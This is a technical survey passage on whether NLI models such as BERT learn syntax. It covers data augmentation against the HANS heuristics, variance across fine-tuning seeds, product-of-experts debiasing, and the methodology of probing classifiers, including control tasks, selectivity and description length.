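### Adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS

McCoy and colleagues then retrained all four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs, about 8% as many as in MNLI's training set. The new pairs covered the same thirty constructions as HANS but included none of its pairs.

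| Model | MNLI test, before → after | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72.4% → 66.0% | 1% → 26% | 2% → 74% | 3% → 100% |
| ESIM | 77.3% → 77.6% | 1% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| SPINN | 67.0% → 63.9% | 2% → 90% | 6% → 100% | 11% → 100% |
| BERT | 84.1% → 84.4% | 16% → 100% | 4% → 100% | 16% → 100% |

All four models also kept at least 92% accuracy on each kind of entailed pair. ESIM reached 100% on every kind of non-entailed pair without pretraining, so its architecture had not been the obstacle. DA's architecture was an obstacle because it ignores word order.

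The 0.3-point gains on MNLI for BERT and ESIM are too small to mean much, but DA lost 6.4 points and SPINN lost 3.1. DA cannot distinguish many of the new counterexamples from entailed pairs with the same words, so it may have stopped using a cue that works well on MNLI.

DA's 100% on the constituent pairs shows that a model can pass this part of HANS without any syntax. In these pairs, a single word determines the label: "because" or "unless", "and" or "or", "remembered" or "said", "certainly" or "probably". A model that has seen enough labelled examples can memorise which words go with which label.

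### A rule or thirty templates?

To test whether the models had only memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, each time leaving six of the thirty constructions out of the added data and testing on those six. The table shows some of BERT's scores when trained on MNLI alone ("before") and when trained with added data that left out the tested construction ("after").

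| Construction left out | Not entailed, before → after | Entailed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ("probably" / "certainly") | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Prepositional phrases | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clauses | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Clause after a verb ("said" / "remembered") | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Clause after "unless" / "because" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
| Main clause beside "unless" / "although" | 0% → 17% | 100% → 97% |
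| Passives | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

BERT did well on adverb pairs with either label, so it must have distinguished "probably" from "certainly" without having seen a HANS-like example of either. ESIM got 100% of the entailment pairs right but only 33% of the non-entailment pairs, so BERT may have relied on what it had learned about these words in pretraining.

BERT's perfect score on "unless" is misleading. It rejected the clause after "unless" every time, but it also rejected the clause after "because" almost every time, so it had only switched from accepting nearly all such clauses to rejecting them.

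Training data meant to correct one surface heuristic can teach a model another, as the passives in HANS show. HANS pairs passive premises such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with both entailed and non-entailed hypotheses, which differ only in the order of their nouns. When the researchers left the entailed passives out of the added training data, every passive premise in it was labelled "non-entailment". BERT then rejected all of the entailed passives, which it had previously got right.

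When the added data left out the construction being tested, BERT's average accuracy over all thirty constructions rose from 12% to 56% on non-entailed pairs and fell from about 97% to 73% on entailed pairs. BERT had therefore learned something more general than the templates, but far short of the correct rule.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on sentences with comparatives, which Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues had published in 2018. For example, "the cat is not nastier than the dog" does not entail "the dog is not nastier than the cat", although both use the same words. HANS contains no comparatives, and most of these sentences use different vocabulary and are rather odd. The added data raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. The researchers suspect that accuracy rose less on the long pairs because most HANS sentences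 are short. A model that had learned how comparatives work would not be so sensitive to length.

### The effect of 405 swapped sentences

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues used much smaller additions to the training data to separate two of the explanations. The "missed connection" hypothesis is that MNLI lacks suitable examples, and the "representational inadequacy" hypothesis is that BERT's pretrained representations lack the syntax. Under the first, a few examples of one construction should also improve performance on others, whereas under the second BERT would need many examples of each.

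Their best method took a hypothesis from MNLI, discarded its premise and paired the sentence with a copy whose subject and object had changed places. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The researchers labelled all of these pairs as not entailed, which is sometimes wrong, since a buyer who met a seller was also met by the seller. They fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each of three quantities of added pairs. These are the mean scores on HANS:

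| HANS pairs | Correct label | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | not entailed | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases | not entailed | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clauses | not entailed | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Passives | not entailed | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All overlap pairs | not entailed | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| All overlap pairs | entailed | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
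| All subsequence pairs | not entailed | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| All subsequence pairs | entailed | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |

Adding 405 pairs made by swapping subject and object, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI, raised accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs from 28% to 71% and left accuracy on MNLI at 84%. A control set of randomly shuffled sentences with random labels did not help. Turning sentences into passives helped much less than swapping subject and object, even on the passives in HANS. Accuracy also rose on prepositional phrases and relative clauses. Min and colleagues regard this as support for the missed connection hypothesis, since they had only swapped subject and object.

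Part of the gain, however, comes from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often, which also lowers its accuracy on entailed pairs. Averaging accuracy across the two labels removes this effect. On overlap pairs, the average rises from 62% to 74% with 405 added pairs, so BERT did get better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs. On subsequence pairs, it rises only from 52% to about 54%, so the apparent improvement there comes mostly from BERT predicting "entailment" less often.

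Passives did not improve at all by this measure. With 1,215 added pairs, BERT predicted entailment for 67% of the entailed passives and 87% of the non-entailed ones. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT's pretraining may not have given it strong enough representations of passives. This is compatible with Goldberg's results on agreement, because a model can get agreement right without identifying who did what to whom. In "The senators were helped by the managers", the grammatical subject is "the senators", but the managers did the helping.

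BERT can learn passives in fine-tuning, though. It got all the overlap pairs right, including passives, when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs that covered every construction. That fits Min and colleagues' suggestion that passives need many more examples than swaps. In general, the number of examples a model needs depends partly on how easily it can extract the feature that the correct rule uses.

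### How much depends on chance

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on plain MNLI 100 times, using the same examples each time, and the resulting models scored anywhere from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS. This variation is hard to explain by the data alone.

The runs behaved similarly on MNLI itself, where any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the development pairs on average. All 100 runs labelled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. In one of those 526 pairs, the premise describes a man who leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. McCoy and colleagues see this error as further evidence, from ordinary text, for the overlap heuristic.

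Their explanation for the differences on HANS is that training can end in many different places. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each point is a possible setting of the network's weights. Training moves downhill to the bottom of a valley. If many valleys are equally deep, the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one the model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) relates a finding by Juneja and colleagues that supports this explanation. The runs that did relatively well on the overlap pairs and the runs that failed badly lie in separate valleys.

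McCoy and colleagues suggest making the outcome less arbitrary by building models with a stronger built-in preference for syntactic rules, or by training on data that cover more linguistic phenomena, so that fewer valleys in the loss surface correspond to rules that ignore syntax. They also expect that repeating the pretraining would make the results vary even more.

A single run measures BERT's handling of passives fairly well, because those scores barely varied, but it is a poor measure of how BERT handles prepositional phrases. Comparing methods is even harder. Scores on the non-entailed overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 12 points across the 100 runs. If two equally good methods both vary this much and a researcher runs each once, the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points, and chance alone will produce a gap of more than 33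 points about one time in twenty. With five runs of each method, the corresponding gap between their average scores is about 15 points. Min and colleagues' improvement from 28% to 71% is far larger than this. McCoy and colleagues' experiments with missing constructions used one trained model each, so their middling scores, such as 43%, are less reliable than the ones near 0% or 100%.

### Training against a known heuristic

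A researcher who knows which heuristic to expect can also change the training procedure and leave the data as they are. Methods of this kind are called debiasing, and one of the best known is the product of experts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, applied it to NLI at about the same time. It works as follows:

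1. Train a small "bias-only" model that sees nothing but the suspect cues, such as how many words the two sentences share. It gives each label *k* a probability *b*(*k*).
2. For each training pair, let the main model, for example BERT, compute its own probability *p*(*k*) for each label. Multiply the two and rescale the results so that they add up to 1: *q*(*k*) = *p*(*k*)*b*(*k*) / Σⱼ *p*(*j*)*b*(*j*).
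3. Compute the loss from the combined prediction, −ln *q*(correct label), and use it to adjust the main model only.
4. After training, discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

Clark and colleagues train the bias-only model first, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train it together with the main model. Either way, the main model gains little by learning what the bias-only model already predicts.

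In ordinary training, an example raises the score of its correct label in proportion to 1 − *p*(correct label). Here the increase is proportional to 1 − *q*(correct label). For example, take a pair with full word overlap, for which the bias-only model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 and each of the other labels 0.05. Suppose BERT has learned nothing yet and gives each label one third, so that *q* equals *b*. In ordinary training, the factor would be 0.67 whichever label is correct. Here it is 0.1 if the correct label is "entailment" and 0.95 if it is "neutral".

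MNLI has 2,158 full-overlap pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it. At the start of ordinary training, the supporting pairs exert a combined push of 1,439 on the model, and the contradicting pairs exert 174. With the product of experts, the figures are 216 and 248, so the contradicting pairs slightly outweigh the supporting ones.

Multiplying the probabilities is justified if, for any given label, the cue is independent of everything else in the pair. Strictly, one should also divide by how common each label is, but this makes no difference on MNLI, where the labels are about equally common. Clark and colleagues showed what can go wrong when the cue is not independent. They added one token to the start of MNLI hypotheses that usually indicated the label, and another to the end that showed when the first was random. The main model learned to recognise the random cases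 and cancel out the bias-only model's prediction in them. Tested alone on those cases, it was biased against the label the first token indicated, giving it an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it about 33%.

To prevent this, Clark and colleagues let the main model decide for each example how much weight to give the bias-only model, and added a penalty to stop it from setting that weight to zero. They had no suitable development data for choosing the size of the penalty, so they chose it using the test sets themselves. This probably makes the method's scores look somewhat better than they should. An appendix to *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* compares several methods, all with BERT:

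| Training method | HANS overall | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 57% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 28% | 5% | 13% |
| 405 swapped pairs added | 63% | 77% | 84% | 97% | 71% | 25% | 23% |
| Product of experts | 67% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 62% | 19% | 30% |
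| Adjustable weight with penalty | 69% | 68% | 84% | 81% | 77% | 45% | 60% |

Of the three remedies, only the product of experts barely reduces accuracy on the entailed pairs. But its 67% is still far below the 100% that BERT reached with 30,000 HANS-like pairs, and it required a bias-only model built around the cues that HANS tests. The method also targets only the model's answers, so the cue may remain in the model's representations.

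### Debiasing results from 2026

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tried to detect heuristics without having to know them in advance. They showed GPT-4o MNLI examples without labels and had it propose surface patterns as short pieces of code. They kept ten patterns that were statistically associated with a label. They then had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and measured how the classifier's prediction changed. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns. For example, rewriting examples so that word overlap was no longer more than half lowered the probability BERT gave to "entailment" by about 13 points. This is more direct evidence that BERT uses overlap than a low score on HANS.

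The patterns then served as input to the bias-only model in a product of experts. Ravuru and Srivastava trained each model with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. The table shows means and standard deviations.

| Model and training | HANS overall | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 52.4% ± 1.7 | 9.5% ± 9.8 | 1.4% ± 1.2 | 5.3% ± 0.9 |
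| BERT-base, product of experts | 63.8% ± 4.1 | 54.3% ± 18.9 | 15.3% ± 2.7 | 29.0% ± 1.9 |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 74.5% ± 1.4 | 80.5% ± 5.5 | 30.2% ± 6.7 | 40.7% ± 4.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, product of experts | 78.0% ± 1.1 | 88.4% ± 2.9 | 36.4% ± 5.1 | 52.0% ± 4.4 |

The product of experts lowered BERT's MNLI score by about one point. A variant that also reweights the training examples did slightly better on HANS, with 65.0% overall. Debiasing clearly helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain because the 54.3% on overlap pairs is the average of three seeds that scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%.

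This matters most for the claim that automatic discovery finds better patterns than simpler methods. Ravuru and Srivastava compared their patterns with those from three simpler methods, such as picking the single words most strongly associated with each label. Each method reached about 40% on the same overlap pairs. The researchers ran these baselines with only one seed to save computing time, and they advise readers to treat the results as a single point of reference. One of the three runs with automatically discovered patterns scored below 40%, so the 14-point advantage could easily be luck.

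RoBERTa learned from the same MNLI pairs as BERT, with the same few counterexamples, and its main advantage was more pretraining. Without any debiasing, it got 80.5% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, far more than BERT did with debiasing. Whether the shortage of counterexamples in MNLI leads to failure therefore depends on a model's pretraining. RoBERTa still scored below chance on the subsequence and constituent pairs, and it failed on most of the non-entailed SNLI pairs with full overlap in Rajaee and colleagues' test.

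## Can a probe succeed by learning the task itself?

Much of the evidence that BERT had learned syntax before fine-tuning on MNLI comes from probes. But a probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, and it can learn a good deal from them. A high score may therefore reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the model already knew.

### How researchers train a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo has two recurrent layers on top of "layer 0", which gives each word a vector that ignores context. One of their tasks was part-of-speech tagging, and the procedure is typical:

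1. Run sentences through the language model and store the vector it computes for each word at one layer. The model's own weights stay frozen.
2. Pair each vector with the tag that a human annotator gave the word. Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, which has 45 tags and about 950,000 words of training text.
3. Train the probe to predict the tag from that one vector. It sees neither the word itself nor its neighbours.
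4. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences that it did not see in training.

The simplest common probe is linear. For a vector *h*, it computes

p(tag | *h*) = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where *A* is a table of weights with one row per tag and *b* adds a constant to each tag's score. The softmax function turns the 45 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so this probe has about 46,000 weights.

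Many researchers have instead used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. An MLP with one hidden layer computes softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)), where *g* sets negative numbers to zero, so it can combine parts of the vector in ways that a weighted sum cannot. With 1,000 hidden units it has about 1.07 million weights, more than one for every word of training text.

### Random tags for every word

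A probe can do well at part-of-speech tagging without finding any grammar in the vectors. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so the probe can identify a word from its vector and assign the tag it had in training. Testing on held-out sentences does little to rule this out, because they mostly contain the same words.

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can achieve this way by giving it a control task. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew a tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. Every occurrence of the word then got that tag, whatever the sentence. The control tags below are invented:

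| | They | run | after | the | morning | run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | verb | preposition | determiner | noun | noun |
| Control tag | adjective | number | verb | noun | determiner | number |

The language model cannot have learned these tags in pretraining, since the researchers made them up afterwards. A probe can get them right only by memorising one tag per word, and for words that never occur in the training text it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang then defined

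selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe is good at the real task and bad at memorising. They obtained these results on ELMo's first recurrent layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
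| Linear, with dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, with dropout | 97.4% | 94.1% | 3.4 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The MLP scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because it scores nearly as high on the random tags. The linear probe's result is stronger evidence, but that probe also memorises a lot.

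Dropout was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time. It sets a random part of the network's input or hidden values to zero at each training step to discourage overfitting to individual examples. It made both MLPs slightly less selective. Dropout and similar methods are meant to close the gap between training and test accuracy, but there is hardly any gap here because a memorised pair of word and tag works just as well on the test sentences. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Training on fewer sentences and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also helped.

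Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. In a second experiment, the probe had to find each word's head, the word it depends on in the parse tree. In the control version, each distinct word followed one of three fixed rules, attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Memorising one of three rules for each word is much easier than memorising one of 45 random tags. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words using a single table of weights, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of only 6.6. Here dropout did help, raising selectivity to 16.7. The MLP with one hidden layer found more of the real heads (92.3%) than the bilinear probe, but its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may be worth using for such a task, because a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some information about syntax trees.

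### Which layer is better?

Researchers often use probes to compare layers, and several earlier studies had found that probes identified parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison and added an untrained network with random weights but the same input word vectors. The control accuracies can be calculated from the other two figures they report.

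| Representation (linear probe) | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer has the higher accuracy, and the second is barely more accurate than a model with random weights, but the second layer is clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word more easily from the first layer's vectors, because that layer is closer to the input, and use the word's identity to guess its tag. If so, the second layer's 96.6% accuracy owes more to what ELMo learned about context than the first layer's accuracy does.

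That is plausible, but the second layer's lead in selectivity comes entirely from its lower score on random tags. The table does not show that parts of speech are easier to read from that layer, and the first layer is still the better input for a tagger.

### Should a probe be as powerful as possible?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the idea of holding the probe back. If probing is supposed to measure how much information a representation *R* contains about a property *T*, they argued, then the quantity to estimate is the mutual information

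I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before one looks at the representation, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(*T* | *R*) directly, but apart from sampling error, a probe's average loss on new data is never lower than H(*T* | *R*). Each probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, it makes no sense to prefer a weaker probe, or to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

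The same reasoning implies that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its vectors. This would also be true of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct, so mutual information cannot show what pretraining has achieved. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, compare this to an intercepted coded message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan even if nobody can decipher it. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should define "ease of extraction" more rigorously, but left that to others.

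They also objected to control tasks. Unlike real words, the words in a control task are never ambiguous, so the ideal probe for the task is a lookup table with no trained weights. Choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, but knowing a language involves memorising a lot, such as its words.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Selectivity was between 40 and 60 percentage points for inflection, such as whether a word is plural or in the past tense. For the base form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", it was close to zero, although accuracy in the early layers was 80% or more. Li and Subramani take this to mean that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy. But a word's spelling nearly always determines its base form, so a lookup table can do this task well, and selectivity would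 be low however well a model represented base forms.

In place of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues proposed a control function, which degrades the representation and leaves the labels alone. Theirs replaced each BERT vector with a vector that is the same for a word in every sentence. The gain is the information lost in the exchange:

gain = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; *c*(*R*))

In tests on eleven languages, multilingual BERT's vectors predicted parts of speech better than fastText's context-free ones in only five, and by less than 9% of the total uncertainty. They predicted the grammatical relation between two words better in all eleven, but by 12% at most. In theory the gain cannot be negative, but for parts of speech in Turkish it was −4%, which shows how far a real probe with limited data can fall short of the ideal one. Most of the information a tagger needs is evidently in the word itself,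 so part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of whether a model represents sentence structure.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had dismissed. They split a probe's average loss into three parts:

loss = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones given the representation. Since H(*T*) is fixed, a low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned its task well. They then showed that selectivity, when computed from losses instead of accuracies, estimates the same quantity as the gain with nearly the same error. In both cases the error is the difference between the KL terms on the real task and on the control.

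This derivation treats the control labels as independent of the representation. Once the labels are drawn, they are no longer independent of it, because the vector identifies the word and the word determines the label. But if the vector always identifies the word, this dependence only changes a constant, and the result still holds for comparing probes on the same representation.

The experimental support is weaker than the theory. Zhu and Rudzicz used both criteria to rank probes with over 10,000 combinations of settings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlate no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. A safer conclusion is that neither criterion ranks probes reliably in this experiment.

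### When the model does the memorising

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where control tasks fail at their purpose, which is to isolate what the probe learns by itself. They appended the word in question to the sentence and had the 2019 language model GPT-2 predict a special symbol for the tag, instead of placing a classifier on top of the model. They froze GPT-2's weights and trained only a prefix, a series of 200 artificial tokens placed before the input.

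| Model | Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 | MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 | Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
| GPT-2 with random weights | Prompting | 13.1% | 7.7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 with random weights | MLP | 47.9% | 45.7% | 2.2 |
| GPT-2 with random weights | Linear | 38.8% | 35.8% | 3.1 |

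With random weights, prompting scores 13.1% on the real tags, about the same as always choosing the most common tag, while the MLP still reaches 47.9%. Prompting learns almost nothing in this setting, although it has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the pretrained model, which would suggest that it learns the most by itself.

All three methods also do much worse on the control tags when GPT-2 has random weights. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe. A probe can look up a word's random tag only if it can identify the word from the representation. Prompting also lets GPT-2 do part of the memorising, because the prefix changes what the network computes at every layer. Low selectivity can mean that the probe is too powerful, but it can also mean that the model makes words easy to identify.

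### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how easily a probe can extract a property by calculating how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. In *mdl probes* (2020), her explanation of the method, Voita sums up the idea by saying that better compression means stronger regularity.

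If a probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, an ideal code needs −log₂ *p* bits to send it. That is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.07 bits for 0.95. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, and sending its weights would cost bits too. The online code gets round this by having both sides train the same probe as they go along:

1. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, starting weights and training procedure, and divide the data into blocks.
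2. The sender transmits the labels of the first block without any model. With *K* possible labels, each one costs log₂ *K* bits.
3. Both sides train the probe on the labels transmitted so far.
4. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4, retraining on all the labels so far, until the receiver has the last block.

Nobody actually sends anything. A researcher trains the probe on growing portions of the data and adds up the bits:

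L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)

Here *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *p*ᵢ is the probe after training on the first *i* blocks, and *j* runs over the labels in block *i* + 1. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data, and the amount transmitted roughly doubled at each step.

Suppose there are 800 words and four tags, so encoding a label takes 2 bits without a model. One probe is trained on the real tags and another on control tags, and both reach 95% accuracy after training on all 800 words. To keep the table simple, suppose also that a probe gives every correct label within a block the same probability.

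| Block | Labels sent | Real tags: probability of correct label | Real tags: bits | Control tags: probability of correct label | Control tags: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1–100 | 100 | 0.25 (no model) | 200 | 0.25 (no model) | 200 |
| Words 101–200 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.25 | 200 |
| Words 201–400 | 200 | 0.80 | 64 | 0.35 | 303 |
| Words 401–800 | 400 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.50 | 400 |
| Total | 800 | | 394 | | 1,103 |

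Accuracy does not distinguish the two tasks, but the control tags take almost three times as many bits to encode. The probe can learn the pattern in the real tags from a few hundred examples, but it has to see each word before it can predict that word's random tag.

Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's tagging data, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one of the least selective probes. Encoding the labels without a model would take over 5,000 kilobits.

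| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: control tags | Kilobits: real tags | Kilobits: control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because neither the vectors at that layer nor the random tags depend on context, while the real tag of "run" changes from sentence to sentence. Still, the random tags take 75% more bits to encode.

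The two remedies rank the other layers differently. The second layer has higher selectivity in these data too, but the first needs fewer bits for the real tags. Description length measures how easily a probe can learn the tags in any way, including by recognising words, with no deduction for ways that seem like cheating.

The main practical advantage of measuring description length is stability. Voita and Titov trained MLP probes of ten sizes on layer 0. Eight of them were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the real tags always had the shorter description length. Changing only the random seed was enough to swap the first and second layers' ranking by accuracy, while their description lengths remained clearly different.

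They also computed a variational code, in which the sender does transmit the probe's weights, using fewer bits for those that need little precision. Its totals followed the same pattern. Training for this code also removes unnecessary units from the probe. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. This agrees with what Hewitt and Liang had found by adjusting the probe by hand, that a small probe is enough for real tags.

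Voita and Titov interpreted the bits the online code uses beyond the final probe's own loss as an implicit description of the probe's weights, but they gave only an informal argument. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this interpretation, showing that this excess is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.

### The number of bits depends on the amount of data

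A description length means little without the size of the dataset. Whitney and colleagues show that the ranking of two representations can flip as the dataset grows. In a simplified version of their example, each label is 0 or 1. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. The other is a string of 100 bits that determines the label exactly, but a probe needs about 100 examples to learn the formula.

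The noisy copy needs about 0.47 bits per label, however many labels there are. The string needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 labels and almost none after that. The noisy copy therefore looks better after 150 labels, with a total of about 70 bits against 100, but worse after 1,000, with about 470 against 100. Whitney and colleagues propose a measure called surplus description length, which fixes in advance the loss that counts as solving the task and adds up only the bits above it. Comparisons by plain description length are still sound if both sides use the same amount of data, but they hold only for that amount.

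Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use the data to choose the probe as well. They score each pair of representation and probe by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability it gives to all the labels, averaged over the probe's possible weights. The real labels get a low probability if the probe is too simple, or if it is so flexible that it spreads its probability over many other labellings. Over 28 tasks, random representations never beat pretrained ones. The best probe varied with the task and the representation, and even linear probes sometimes overfitted, so always using a linear probe is not safe.

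### Cues that random labels miss

Researchers still commonly use control tasks. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use selectivity to track what two language models can represent at 19 points during pretraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents selectivity as the way to check a probe and takes a high value as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

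A control task only detects memorisation of whatever the researcher attached the random labels to. If the labels are attached to single words, it detects memorised words. Wang and colleagues also probe for statistics of word pairs, and give each pair its own random value. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Early steps succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. Random labels for words would have missed this, and the researchers assigned the labels to positions instead. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build a control for a property of a whole sentence.

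Researchers can also easily rule out memorisation without a control task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, and tests the probe only on words that aren't in its training data, so memorised answers don't help it.

None of these checks detects a cue that also works for new words. Hewitt and Liang's MLP often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, though the annotators had tagged it as singular. They suspect that the MLP had learned signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them. In English, the ending "-s" usually marks a plural noun, so a probe that relies on it gets more real tags right, even for words it has never seen. The cue doesn't help with the random tags, so the probe's selectivity goes up. Its description length also goes down, because a few examples are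 enough to learn what "-s" usually means.

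## Can a probe mistake a surface cue for syntax?

A probe can score highly without memorising anything if the property it is meant to find correlates with something simpler. In ordinary English text, a noun's grammatical role correlates with the word itself, its position and its distance from the verb. A probe trained on such text may learn to read one of these cues from the representations, and researchers may then credit the model with knowing grammar.

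### When "subject" and "first noun" coincide

Suppose a probe must identify which of two nouns is the subject in each of 1,000 clauses. BERT's input vectors contain each word's position, so the probe can easily identify which noun comes first. It can also use the words themselves to identify which noun refers to a living thing.

| Clause | Subject | Clauses of this kind | Correct rule gets right | "First noun" gets right | "Living thing" gets right |
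|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef chopped the onion | chef | 850 | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| The storm delayed the pilot | storm | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| the onion that the chef chopped | chef | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All clauses | | 1,000 | 100% | 95% | 90% |

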